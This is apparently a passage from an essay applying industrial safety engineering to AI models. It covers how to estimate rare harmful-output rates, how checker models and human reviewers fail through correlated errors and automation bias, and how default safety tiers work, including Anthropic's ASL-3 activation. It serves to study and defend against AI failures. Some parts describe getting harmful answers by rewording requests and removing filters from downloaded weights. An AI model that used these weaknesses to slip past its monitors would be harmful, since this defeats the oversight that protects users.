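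so the same clean result is compatible with 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to ten a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one. If a model is expected to average one failure a day, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, because some days have several and others have none.

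As with any statistical testing, the cases must be representative and testers must recognize every failure. The formulas also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and they require a definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only; harmful answers and failures to refuse; and harmful answers, failures to refuse, and gibberish. The models' relative failure rates depended on the definition. Models with similar scores in a category of tests could also differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at deployment scale.

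Most wrong answers hurt nobody, so an analyst who wants to estimate injuries must multiply this count of failures by the probability that a failure leads to injury.

The count also has to come from someone who can see every deployment. If a thousand companies share the billion daily queries equally, each would expect one dangerous failure every 100 days and might reasonably consider this rare. Across all of them there would be ten a day, but only the developer can see this, and only if it hosts the model. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, probably nobody knows N.

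### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. A language model's output is partly random, so a test also contains information about how likely a failure is. A model might produce dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts at one question and once in a billion at another, but it would probably pass a single test on either.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this extra information to forecast failures in larger deployments. The paper defines a question's elicitation probability as the probability that the question produces a given behavior. Its method has four steps.

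1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each question in a small test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer questions. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one question in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

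The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

They could then estimate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when every query has its own probability:

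1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The forecasts were tested on questions written by an AI model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to obtain instructions for making the substance. Each forecast was based on 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared with the results from a much larger set. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

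Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 questions were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, but they still narrow the range much more than a clean test result alone. With an error of that size, a forecast of ten failures a day would put the true figure between one every two days and 200 a day, whereas 100,000 clean tests are consistent with anything up to 30,000 a day. Aggregate risk could also be high when no single question was likely to elicit a failure, so a developer can't rule it out by fixing the few worst prompts.

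Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses other ways of conveying the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled complete answers to 10,000 questions and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst question were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

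The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this directly would take an enormous number of queries. Their test and deployment questions also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when they fail and real users find new uses. A developer could reduce both problems by refitting the line to real queries after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

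Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed the first step, estimating a tiny elicitation probability without sampling thousands of answers. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always picking the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

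The method is importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. It samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, whose internal activity has been altered so that it often gives harmful answers, and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 40 percent of the time, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 0.4 ÷ 4,000, or one in 10,000. In practice each answer has its own correction factor, and the method averages the results.

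The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance when the request was reworded with the same meaning. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a deployment where millions of people phrase things differently. Estimates for many wordings worked better. Using 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests, Angell and colleagues could reliably approximate the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent.

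This method requires the model's weights, so an integrator that rents a model over the internet can't use it. The models tested were small by current standards and answered single questions without extended reasoning, and an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. The judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare, because a few false alarms in 10,000 answers can outnumber the real failures.

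*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of the probability of severe overuse of computing resources in ten open-weight and two frontier models, using a method that doesn't require access to a model's internals. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. A developer should state the prompt mix alongside any failure rate it publishes, because the rate may be very different for users with a different mix.

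### One flaw in many products

Multiplying the number of deployments by the probability that each one fails gives the right average even when failures occur together, but it doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to summarize medication records, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that kills one patient. If the hospitals use unrelated software, about ten patients die each year, in separate incidents. If they all use one model with one flaw, and the same event triggers it everywhere, there is a 1 percent chance per year that 1,000 patients die and a 99 percent chance that none do. The expected number of deaths is ten a year in both cases.

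A new version of the model that reaches every hospital overnight could trigger failures at many of them at once, and so could a newly approved drug whose name the model confuses with an older one. An attack prompt that works on the model in one product may also work in many others.

Products that share a model rarely all fail at the same time. Hospitals have different record formats, instructions and filters, and some of these will happen to block the error. Failures across products are probably partly correlated, but a developer can't assume that the correlation is weak.

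The FAA explains that calculated failure probabilities often assume that failures are independent, which may not be true in practice. Aviation engineers therefore carry out a common mode analysis, which looks for errors in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could defeat several protections at once. They do this for the systems within an airplane, but a model developer would need to do it across customers, checking which products would fail together and whether any of them back each other up.

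Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from tests. If a flaw appears only in records that mention the new drug, 100,000 clean tests on older records are no evidence against it. The rule of three would still give a bound of 3 in 100,000, but only for the old mix of records.

It is less clear whether 1,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over a century. A 1 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is 50 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more. That limit applies to a single industrial activity, which need not be in one place, since HSE includes cross-country pipelines and railway lines. However, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, favors the expected number of deaths as a measure because research had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight. By that measure, the two hospital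 cases are equally bad.

Simultaneous failures are harder to recover from than isolated ones, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. If software fails at one hospital, its staff can get help from elsewhere, but if it fails at a thousand hospitals together, they all need specialists, spare capacity and alternative software at once. However, a shared flaw can also be easier to correct. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw a bad version from every customer within hours, if someone notices the problem and the old version is still available.

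### Does counting uses penalize popular products?

A developer with a popular model could object that its success counts against it. In a hypothetical example, two assistants have users who each ask ten questions a day. The example assumes that one dangerous failure in 100 kills one user and nobody else.

| | Popular assistant | Specialist assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
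| Dangerous failures per query | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| A user's risk of death per year | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 27,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 37 | 0.4 |
| Expected deaths if a bad update causes failures on 1 query in 10,000 for one day | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The popular assistant is 100 times safer for each user than the specialist one, but it causes about 100 times as many deaths. If all its users moved to assistants as unreliable as the specialist one, about 3,650 people a year would die instead of 37. A rule based only on total deaths could therefore encourage many small, less safe products. A company might even split one model among ten brands to lower the total for each.

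Benefits grow with use too. HSE notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year in Britain but saves many more lives by powering homes, elevators and life support machines. A popular assistant may likewise prevent more deaths than it causes, for example by telling people with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance.

This is a good argument against banning the popular assistant, but a weaker one against building it more carefully. Developers have to do much of the work for an integrity level only once, however many people use the model, so the same spending prevents more deaths in the popular assistant than in one with fewer users.

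The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and it mentioned a suggestion that a company might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit on a safety measure. Suppose a safety improvement costs £20 million and halves an assistant's failures for five years. In the specialist assistant, it would prevent about 0.9 deaths, worth £1.5 million. The cost is 13 times the benefit, so the company could reasonably refuse. In the popular assistant, it would prevent about 91 deaths, worth £151 million. The cost is then about an eighth of the benefit, and refusing would be hard to defend.

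The benefits also don't always go to the people at risk. A hospital may save money with automated summaries while its patients bear the risk that a summary leaves out an allergy. A single total of everyone's gains and losses would hide this.

Regulators haven't fully settled the matter either. When HSE issued that guidance, it expected companies to consider reasonably priced ways to reduce the risk of large accidents, but its policy was not to enforce reductions on that ground alone.

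### Reporting both risks and setting the level

The developer can report individual risk, aggregate risk and the size of the worst plausible single event side by side. In the example, the popular assistant's individual risk is below HSE's broadly acceptable limit. A regulator that saw only this figure might ask for nothing more, and would miss the 37 expected deaths a year and the possibility of 1,000 from one bad update. The specialist assistant causes few deaths in total, so a regulator that saw only the totals would neglect its users, who each face a risk well above the broadly acceptable limit.

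Turning an aggregate figure into an integrity level is harder, because the result depends on the unit used to measure failures. Suppose a developer and its regulator will tolerate one severe event a year from a model, and divide this equally among ten functions that could cause one, much as the British authority divided its target among 100 failure conditions. Each function is then allowed 0.1 events a year. If one function answers the 1.4 million daily questions about children's symptoms, its limit is about one severe event per five billion questions. This is 50,000 times lower than the lowest failure probability per demand in IEC 61508.

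But the IEC's hourly bands apply when demands are this frequent. An allowance of 0.1 events a year is about 0.000011 an hour, slightly too lenient even for SIL 1. The per-question and hourly figures express the same requirement, because the service answers about 58,000 of these questions every hour. The IEC's bands suit a single installation and give misleading results when an analyst treats a worldwide service as one installation.

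A better approach is to set the level from severity and the risk to an individual, as if the model had only one customer. Aggregate exposure can then raise the level but never lower it. Successive SILs differ by a factor of ten, so the developer could add one level for each factor of ten by which expected harm exceeds the tolerable total. If the tolerable total for the popular assistant were four deaths a year, its 37 expected deaths would raise the level by one. The count should include every product that uses the same weights or a version trained further from them, so that companies can't reduce it by dividing a model among brands.

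The developer would also need to repeat the calculation as use grows. A model that receives a million queries a day at launch may receive a billion a day one year later. Its expected daily failures would then be a thousand times higher, even if the model had not changed.

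## Crediting safeguards and human review

Aggregate exposure can raise a safety integrity level, and safeguards can lower it. If something outside the model reliably stops its errors from hurting anyone, less depends on the model being right. The relief valve in the reactor example lowered the level required of the shutdown function from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

Process plants, carmakers and aircraft makers all have rules for crediting safeguards. The calculations differ, but all the rules require a safeguard to be independent of the system it guards. That independence is hard to show for most safeguards around an AI model.

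### Protection layers in process plants

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), process engineers take one accident scenario, estimate how often its cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. A reference table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives screening values of 1 in 100 for a relief valve and 1 in 10 for a plant's ordinary control system.

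The same sum works for a hospital. Suppose an AI model leaves allergies out of its summaries, and this would cause ten harmful prescriptions a year if nothing intervened. The prescribing software compares every order with the original record and misses one conflict in 100. A pharmacist also reads the original record and misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated,

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one harmful prescription in a century. But if the pharmacist reads only the AI's summary, the allergy is missing there too. The pharmacist then adds nothing, and the result is one in ten years.

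GE's instructions for its LOPA software list four requirements that a safeguard must meet to count as a layer: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. They come from IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. According to the consultancy Primatech, a safeguard is auditable if engineers can periodically confirm that it works and achieves its stated failure probability. If several safeguards depend on one another, the analyst can credit only one.

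IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system at a factor of ten. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, Ed Marszal says that a standby copy of the control system isn't redundancy. An AI model used as a safeguard is also complex and not built to a safety standard, so a factor of ten seems a sensible ceiling for it too.

Companies have an incentive to stretch these rules. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), written by the people who invented LOPA, describes many abuses as now ingrained across the chemical industry.

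### Splitting a level between two parts

ISO 26262 has a similar step called ASIL decomposition. Engineers assign redundant requirements for the same safety goal to sufficiently independent elements, each of which must be able to achieve the goal on its own (definition quoted in Texas Instruments' *C2000 MCU SafeTI control solutions*, 2019).

*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, counts QM, the ordinary quality process, as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4. When a safety requirement is split into two parts, their values must add up to that of the original level. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the permitted splits.

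| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

The splits with QM are the most useful for AI because they move the rigorous requirements to a part that engineers know how to build. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes a monitor that checks a machine learning component from outside and, when it detects danger, stops the component or substitutes a safe value. If the two are sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor takes over the component's SIL or ASIL.

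A safeguard that stops the system can be credited only if stopping is safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes it is, although a self-driving car can't safely switch off in traffic. Blocking a chatbot's answer is usually safe, but it may not be when the user is asking about an overdose.

Aviation has stricter rules, which apply to a functional failure set, a minimal combination of failures that together cause a dangerous condition. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* (Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues) gives two options. Either one member of the set keeps the full level and the others drop by at most two levels, or two members drop by one level and the rest by at most two.

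*Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented a draft of these rules for Boeing. No member may fall below the level that its own failure would require, and the work of integrating the members stays at the top level. Engineers can't split a level repeatedly until four level D parts add up to a level A function.

Carmakers could therefore build an AI model to QM if a fully independent monitor guarded it against a catastrophic failure, while aircraft makers would still have to build the same model to level C.

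### How engineers show independence

*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes a motor with an ASIL D requirement that it must not start at the wrong moment. An unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain speed, so the engineers add a speed sensor and software that blocks the motor above that speed.

This addition doesn't lower any ASIL, because the new software runs on the same processor as the software it guards and shares its operating system, firmware and memory, so one fault could make both fail. The engineers then move the check to a separate, simple chip with its own clock and power supply. The chip is assigned ASIL D, and the main software needs only QM. The targets for random hardware failures stay at ASIL D throughout.

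To show that the two parts are sufficiently independent, engineers look for common causes that would disable both at once and for cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes the other to fail. If they can't show sufficient independence, both parts keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

Beland distinguishes functional independence, where the parts have different requirements, from design independence, where they have different designs. Physical separation doesn't affect the assigned level, so running two copies of a model in different data centers would not lower it.

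For an AI model and its safeguard, an assessor could check whether they:

- learned from the same data or come from the same base model;
- read the same input, including any mistakes in it;
- change in the same update;
- can influence each other, for example because the checker reads the model's own explanation.

### The usual safeguards

The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether the idea of a "guardrail", a term people often use for everything around a model, is too simple. It draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. Safety engineers traditionally prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they add protective equipment, and they rely on warnings and human care only for the remaining risk.

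In the hospital, removing the hazard means giving the model no way to change a prescription. A fixed dose limit in an infusion pump might be the protective equipment, and the clinician who reads the summary provides the human care. The table lists the usual safeguards in roughly this order.

| Safeguard | Independence from the model | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and access | High, if ordinary software enforces them | Full for actions the model can no longer take, none for advice that people follow |
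| Conventional interlock | High | Up to the level that its builders achieved |
| Input and output filters | Varies, since many filters are trained models | At most a factor of ten, with tests on the specific hazard |
| Second model as checker | Low until someone measures it | The measured reduction, up to a factor of ten |
| Human review | Depends on whether the reviewer sees the original information | A factor of ten at most, with evidence from the same task |

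Interlocks also have an advantage because Beland's draft allows simple devices to count as level A if engineers can fully test or analyze them. Nobody can fully test or analyze a language model, or a filter built from one.

Filters catch some hazards better than others. A filter can look for instructions for making a weapon, but it can't recognize a wrong dose unless it has information about the patient. LOPA requires safeguards to be specific, so "filtering" can't receive a single credit across all hazards.

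### How often models make the same mistake

A second model may not make errors independently of the first, even if it comes from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

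Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the first model's. Suppose also that it gets 30 percent of the first model's failures wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those. It then misses

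0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

or 18 percent of the errors. That is a worthwhile improvement, but a layer must miss no more than 10 percent to earn one SIL.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1 percent. Developers who compare models two at a time may therefore underestimate how often a whole group fails together, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

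In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time and often outvoted the correct answer.

Some of this correlation comes from the questions. In tests based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Mixing different models doesn't remove this effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes in an answer key can also make models look more alike than they are. It found an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors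 of two small models on estimation questions, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values.

Combining models reduces errors in some tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also treats using different vendors as weak evidence that models' errors are independent, and calls for measuring the correlation between those errors again after every model update.

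### How often people accept wrong advice

A human reviewer doesn't share the model's training data, but the model's answer may influence the reviewer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

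Other results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

A difference in procedure may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. The public and the cadets answered before they saw the AI's answers, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that this order reduces over-reliance. A hospital could ask its clinicians to read the full record before the summary, but they would then have little need for the summary.

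Much of the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, also comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did their real tasks, though the radiologists are a worrying exception.

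These figures are relevant to the controllability rating in ISO 26262. If at least 90 percent of people can avoid the harm, the rating improves from C3 to C2, which lowers the ASIL by one. LOPA has the same threshold, because a factor of ten means catching nine errors in ten. Even the very experienced radiologists were far below 90 percent. The public and the cadets appear to reach it, but their figures include only people who switched to the wrong advice, not those who had the same wrong answer from the start.

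A driver also usually notices when an airbag fires, but a reviewer first has to realize that a fluent summary is wrong. The safest starting rating for human review is therefore C3, which gives it no credit. An integrator can claim C2 after planting realistic errors in its own workflow and counting how many its reviewers catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so results from another workplace aren't enough.

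### What the developer can credit

A developer that doesn't know how its model will be used should credit only the safeguards that it ships and enforces in every deployment. An output filter on a hosted model qualifies if no customer can switch it off and tests support the claimed risk reduction. The integrator can credit a pharmacist, a dose limit in a pump or a plant's shutdown system, but the developer can't, because it has no way to know whether a deployment will include them.

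This division also prevents double counting. Suppose a function would need SIL 3 without human review. The hospital credits its pharmacist's review with one level and looks for a model that supports SIL 2. The developer offers a model as suitable for SIL 2, but built it only for SIL 1 and counted on a reviewer for the other level. The hospital and the developer have both counted the same pharmacist's review, so the function is one level short.

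The rule will overstate the level for many products, since most have some further protection. A developer can deal with this by publishing a second, lower level that applies only when a specified safeguard is in place. The safeguard then becomes an assumption of use.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer gives it no credit for outside safeguards, because anyone who runs the model can leave out a filter supplied with the weights. Training the model to refuse certain requests doesn't count either, because it is part of the model, and users can train the model further. The same model can therefore need a higher level as a download than as a hosted service.

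For ordinary uses, the company that runs a downloaded model can regain the credit by adding its own safeguards. Its copy changes only when it chooses, so its measurements of a checker or a reviewer stay valid for longer than those made by a customer of a hosted model. These safeguards earn no credit against deliberate misuse, such as building a weapon, because the attacker can be the one running the model. The developer then has to either meet the full level through the weights alone, for example by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or not release them.

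## Setting a default tier when the analysis cannot be finished

A developer may reach its release date with large parts of the hazard analysis unfinished. It may not know whether engineers ask its model about relief valves, or how many of its customers employ a pharmacist who reads the original record. It still has to assign the model a level, and a default tier is the level that applies until someone produces evidence for a different one. A developer with no default rule has in effect chosen the lowest level, because nothing obliges it to do more.

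A default rule must state when it applies, which level it imposes and what evidence is needed to lift it. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies have answered these questions quite differently, and some of their answers suit a general-purpose model better than others.

### Medical software: Class C until someone shows otherwise

IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. Roughly, an error in Class A software can't injure anyone, one in Class B can't injure anyone seriously, and one in Class C can kill. If a manufacturer assigns no class, clause 4.3 puts the software and all its components in Class C, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers. IEC's *Amendment 1* clarified the classification requirements in 2015 but kept the default.

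A manufacturer can lower the class from the default by analyzing the hazards and crediting protection outside the software. For example, the shape of a device may prevent a moving part from trapping a finger, or a motor may be unable to exceed a safe speed whatever the software commands. A person who checks the values before anyone acts on them can also count, but the manufacturer usually has to run usability tests to show the check works. A software component that monitors another component of the same system doesn't lower the class.

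Following this default takes little extra work. For Class A, the manufacturer documents the requirements and the release, and tests the system. Class B adds the architecture and further verification, and Class C adds the detailed design. The Johner Institute recommends building everything to Class C. It considers many arguments over B or C a waste of time, because professional developers would do the detailed design anyway and the argument can take more time than choosing Class B would save.

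That advice works because the strictest class requires little more than good practice, whereas the strictest level for a general-purpose model might require methods that nobody has yet developed. An infusion pump manufacturer also knows what its product is for, so it can always finish its analysis, and it gets Class C by default only if it doesn't do the work. A model developer could do all the work available to it and still have to accept the default.

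### US government computers: the highest rating wins

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, addresses a different problem, which is how to assign a single category to a federal computer system that holds many kinds of information, some sensitive and some trivial. For each type of information, the agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The system takes the highest rating in each of these three areas. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then uses the highest of the three as the category of the whole system.

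In the example below, the ratings for investigative records come from NIST, as Knox Systems reports them, and the ratings for the telephone list are made up.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative records | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Staff telephone list | Low | Low | Low |
| System that holds both | High | Moderate | Moderate |

The system's overall category is high, and the telephone list gets the same protection as the investigations.

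NIST also publishes a catalog of common information types with a provisional rating for each. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Data Classification* (2026) explains that agencies adjust these ratings before making them final. An agency therefore starts with a reasonable guess instead of no rating or the highest one. A regulator or an industry body could likewise publish provisional severity ratings for common AI uses, such as medication questions or code review, and developers would adjust them using their own evidence.

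The FIPS rule depends on the agency being able to list its information types. If a developer applied the same rule to uses, a model that writes birthday cards and summarizes medication histories would take the rating of the medication histories. IEC 61508 likewise requires shared parts to meet the highest level among the functions they serve. But nobody has a complete list of a general-purpose model's uses, so the rule would nearly always give the top rating. A developer also can't lower the rating the way an agency can by moving the investigative records to another computer, because the model's knowledge of drug doses can't be moved out of its weights.

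### The EU's presumptions

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covers AI systems that a provider presents as broadly applicable. If the provider doesn't consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, those uses are treated as part of its intended purpose, and the system counts as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

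To avoid the default, the provider must describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials, including contracts, usage policies, advertisements and technical documentation. Providers make this assessment themselves, under the supervision of national authorities. Another company that later gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations.

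The trigger suits general-purpose products because it doesn't require anyone to predict a particular use. The condition for lifting the default is much weaker, since it concerns what the provider writes rather than what users do. A developer could rewrite its terms and advertisements consistently, leave the model unchanged, and have a good case that the default no longer applies. For an integrity level, the developer should also have to show that something enforces the stated limits and that usage data don't contradict them.

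The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation was to run until 23 June 2026, with a final version to follow. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

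The EU has also been slow to settle what the high-risk category requires in practice, and a default tier is of limited use if developers can't find out what it requires. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonized standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

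For models, as opposed to systems, the AI Act has a numerical threshold. As published in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The presumption stands unless the Commission accepts that argument.

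A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, without judging how the model will be used. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a model below the threshold can still tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, and one above it may do little besides translate. The presumption is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor guide to how much rigor a particular function needs.

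Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models define their own tiers for each systemic risk. They must base the tiers mainly on capabilities, include at least one that the model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different tiers. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonized standard, but that only a harmonized standard gives a provider the presumption that it complies.

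### Anthropic's step up to ASL-3

AI companies have used their own defaults for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. ASLs are capability tiers rather than integrity levels, but the default rule would work for either.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, all models started at ASL-2. When a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, the company had to show that the new model was unlikely to reach any of the policy's capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach that threshold, it would act as though the model had passed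 it. It would apply ASL-3 and then check that ASL-4 wasn't necessary.

Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company could therefore no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which is also when the developer most needs the results.

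The safeguards were narrow. Filters built from language models checked inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons, and were meant to stop attacks that work reliably across many such requests. Anthropic wrote that the filters were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Vetted customers with legitimate work could get exemptions from some filters. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

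This is close to setting a default for one function, withholding help with biological weapons, while leaving other functions where they were. The narrow scope limited the drawbacks. Anthropic expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, but a user who wanted help with a cover letter would not have noticed a difference.

Anthropic reserved the right to return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the threshold. Nothing suggests that those tests ever gave a clear answer. In February 2026, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful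 models are also available by the time studies like this finish.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) kept the ASL-3 protections but, for higher levels of capability, replaced the AI Safety Levels with a table of thresholds. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations mostly call for a strong argument that the developer has contained the risk, without prescribing the safeguards. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone and unconditionally. It does promise to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

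One reason for the change was that ambiguous tests left Anthropic itself uncertain, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Another was that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". A third was that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fixed lists of controls for future capabilities had also proved too rigid, according to an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

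I find the first two reasons fairly convincing. A default isn't much use if it requires a level nobody can reach, and arguments are more flexible than lists. But an argument-based rule gives up the known consequence that the 2025 rule set for failing to finish the analysis. Instead, somebody has to judge whether an argument is strong, and the company will often be judging its own.

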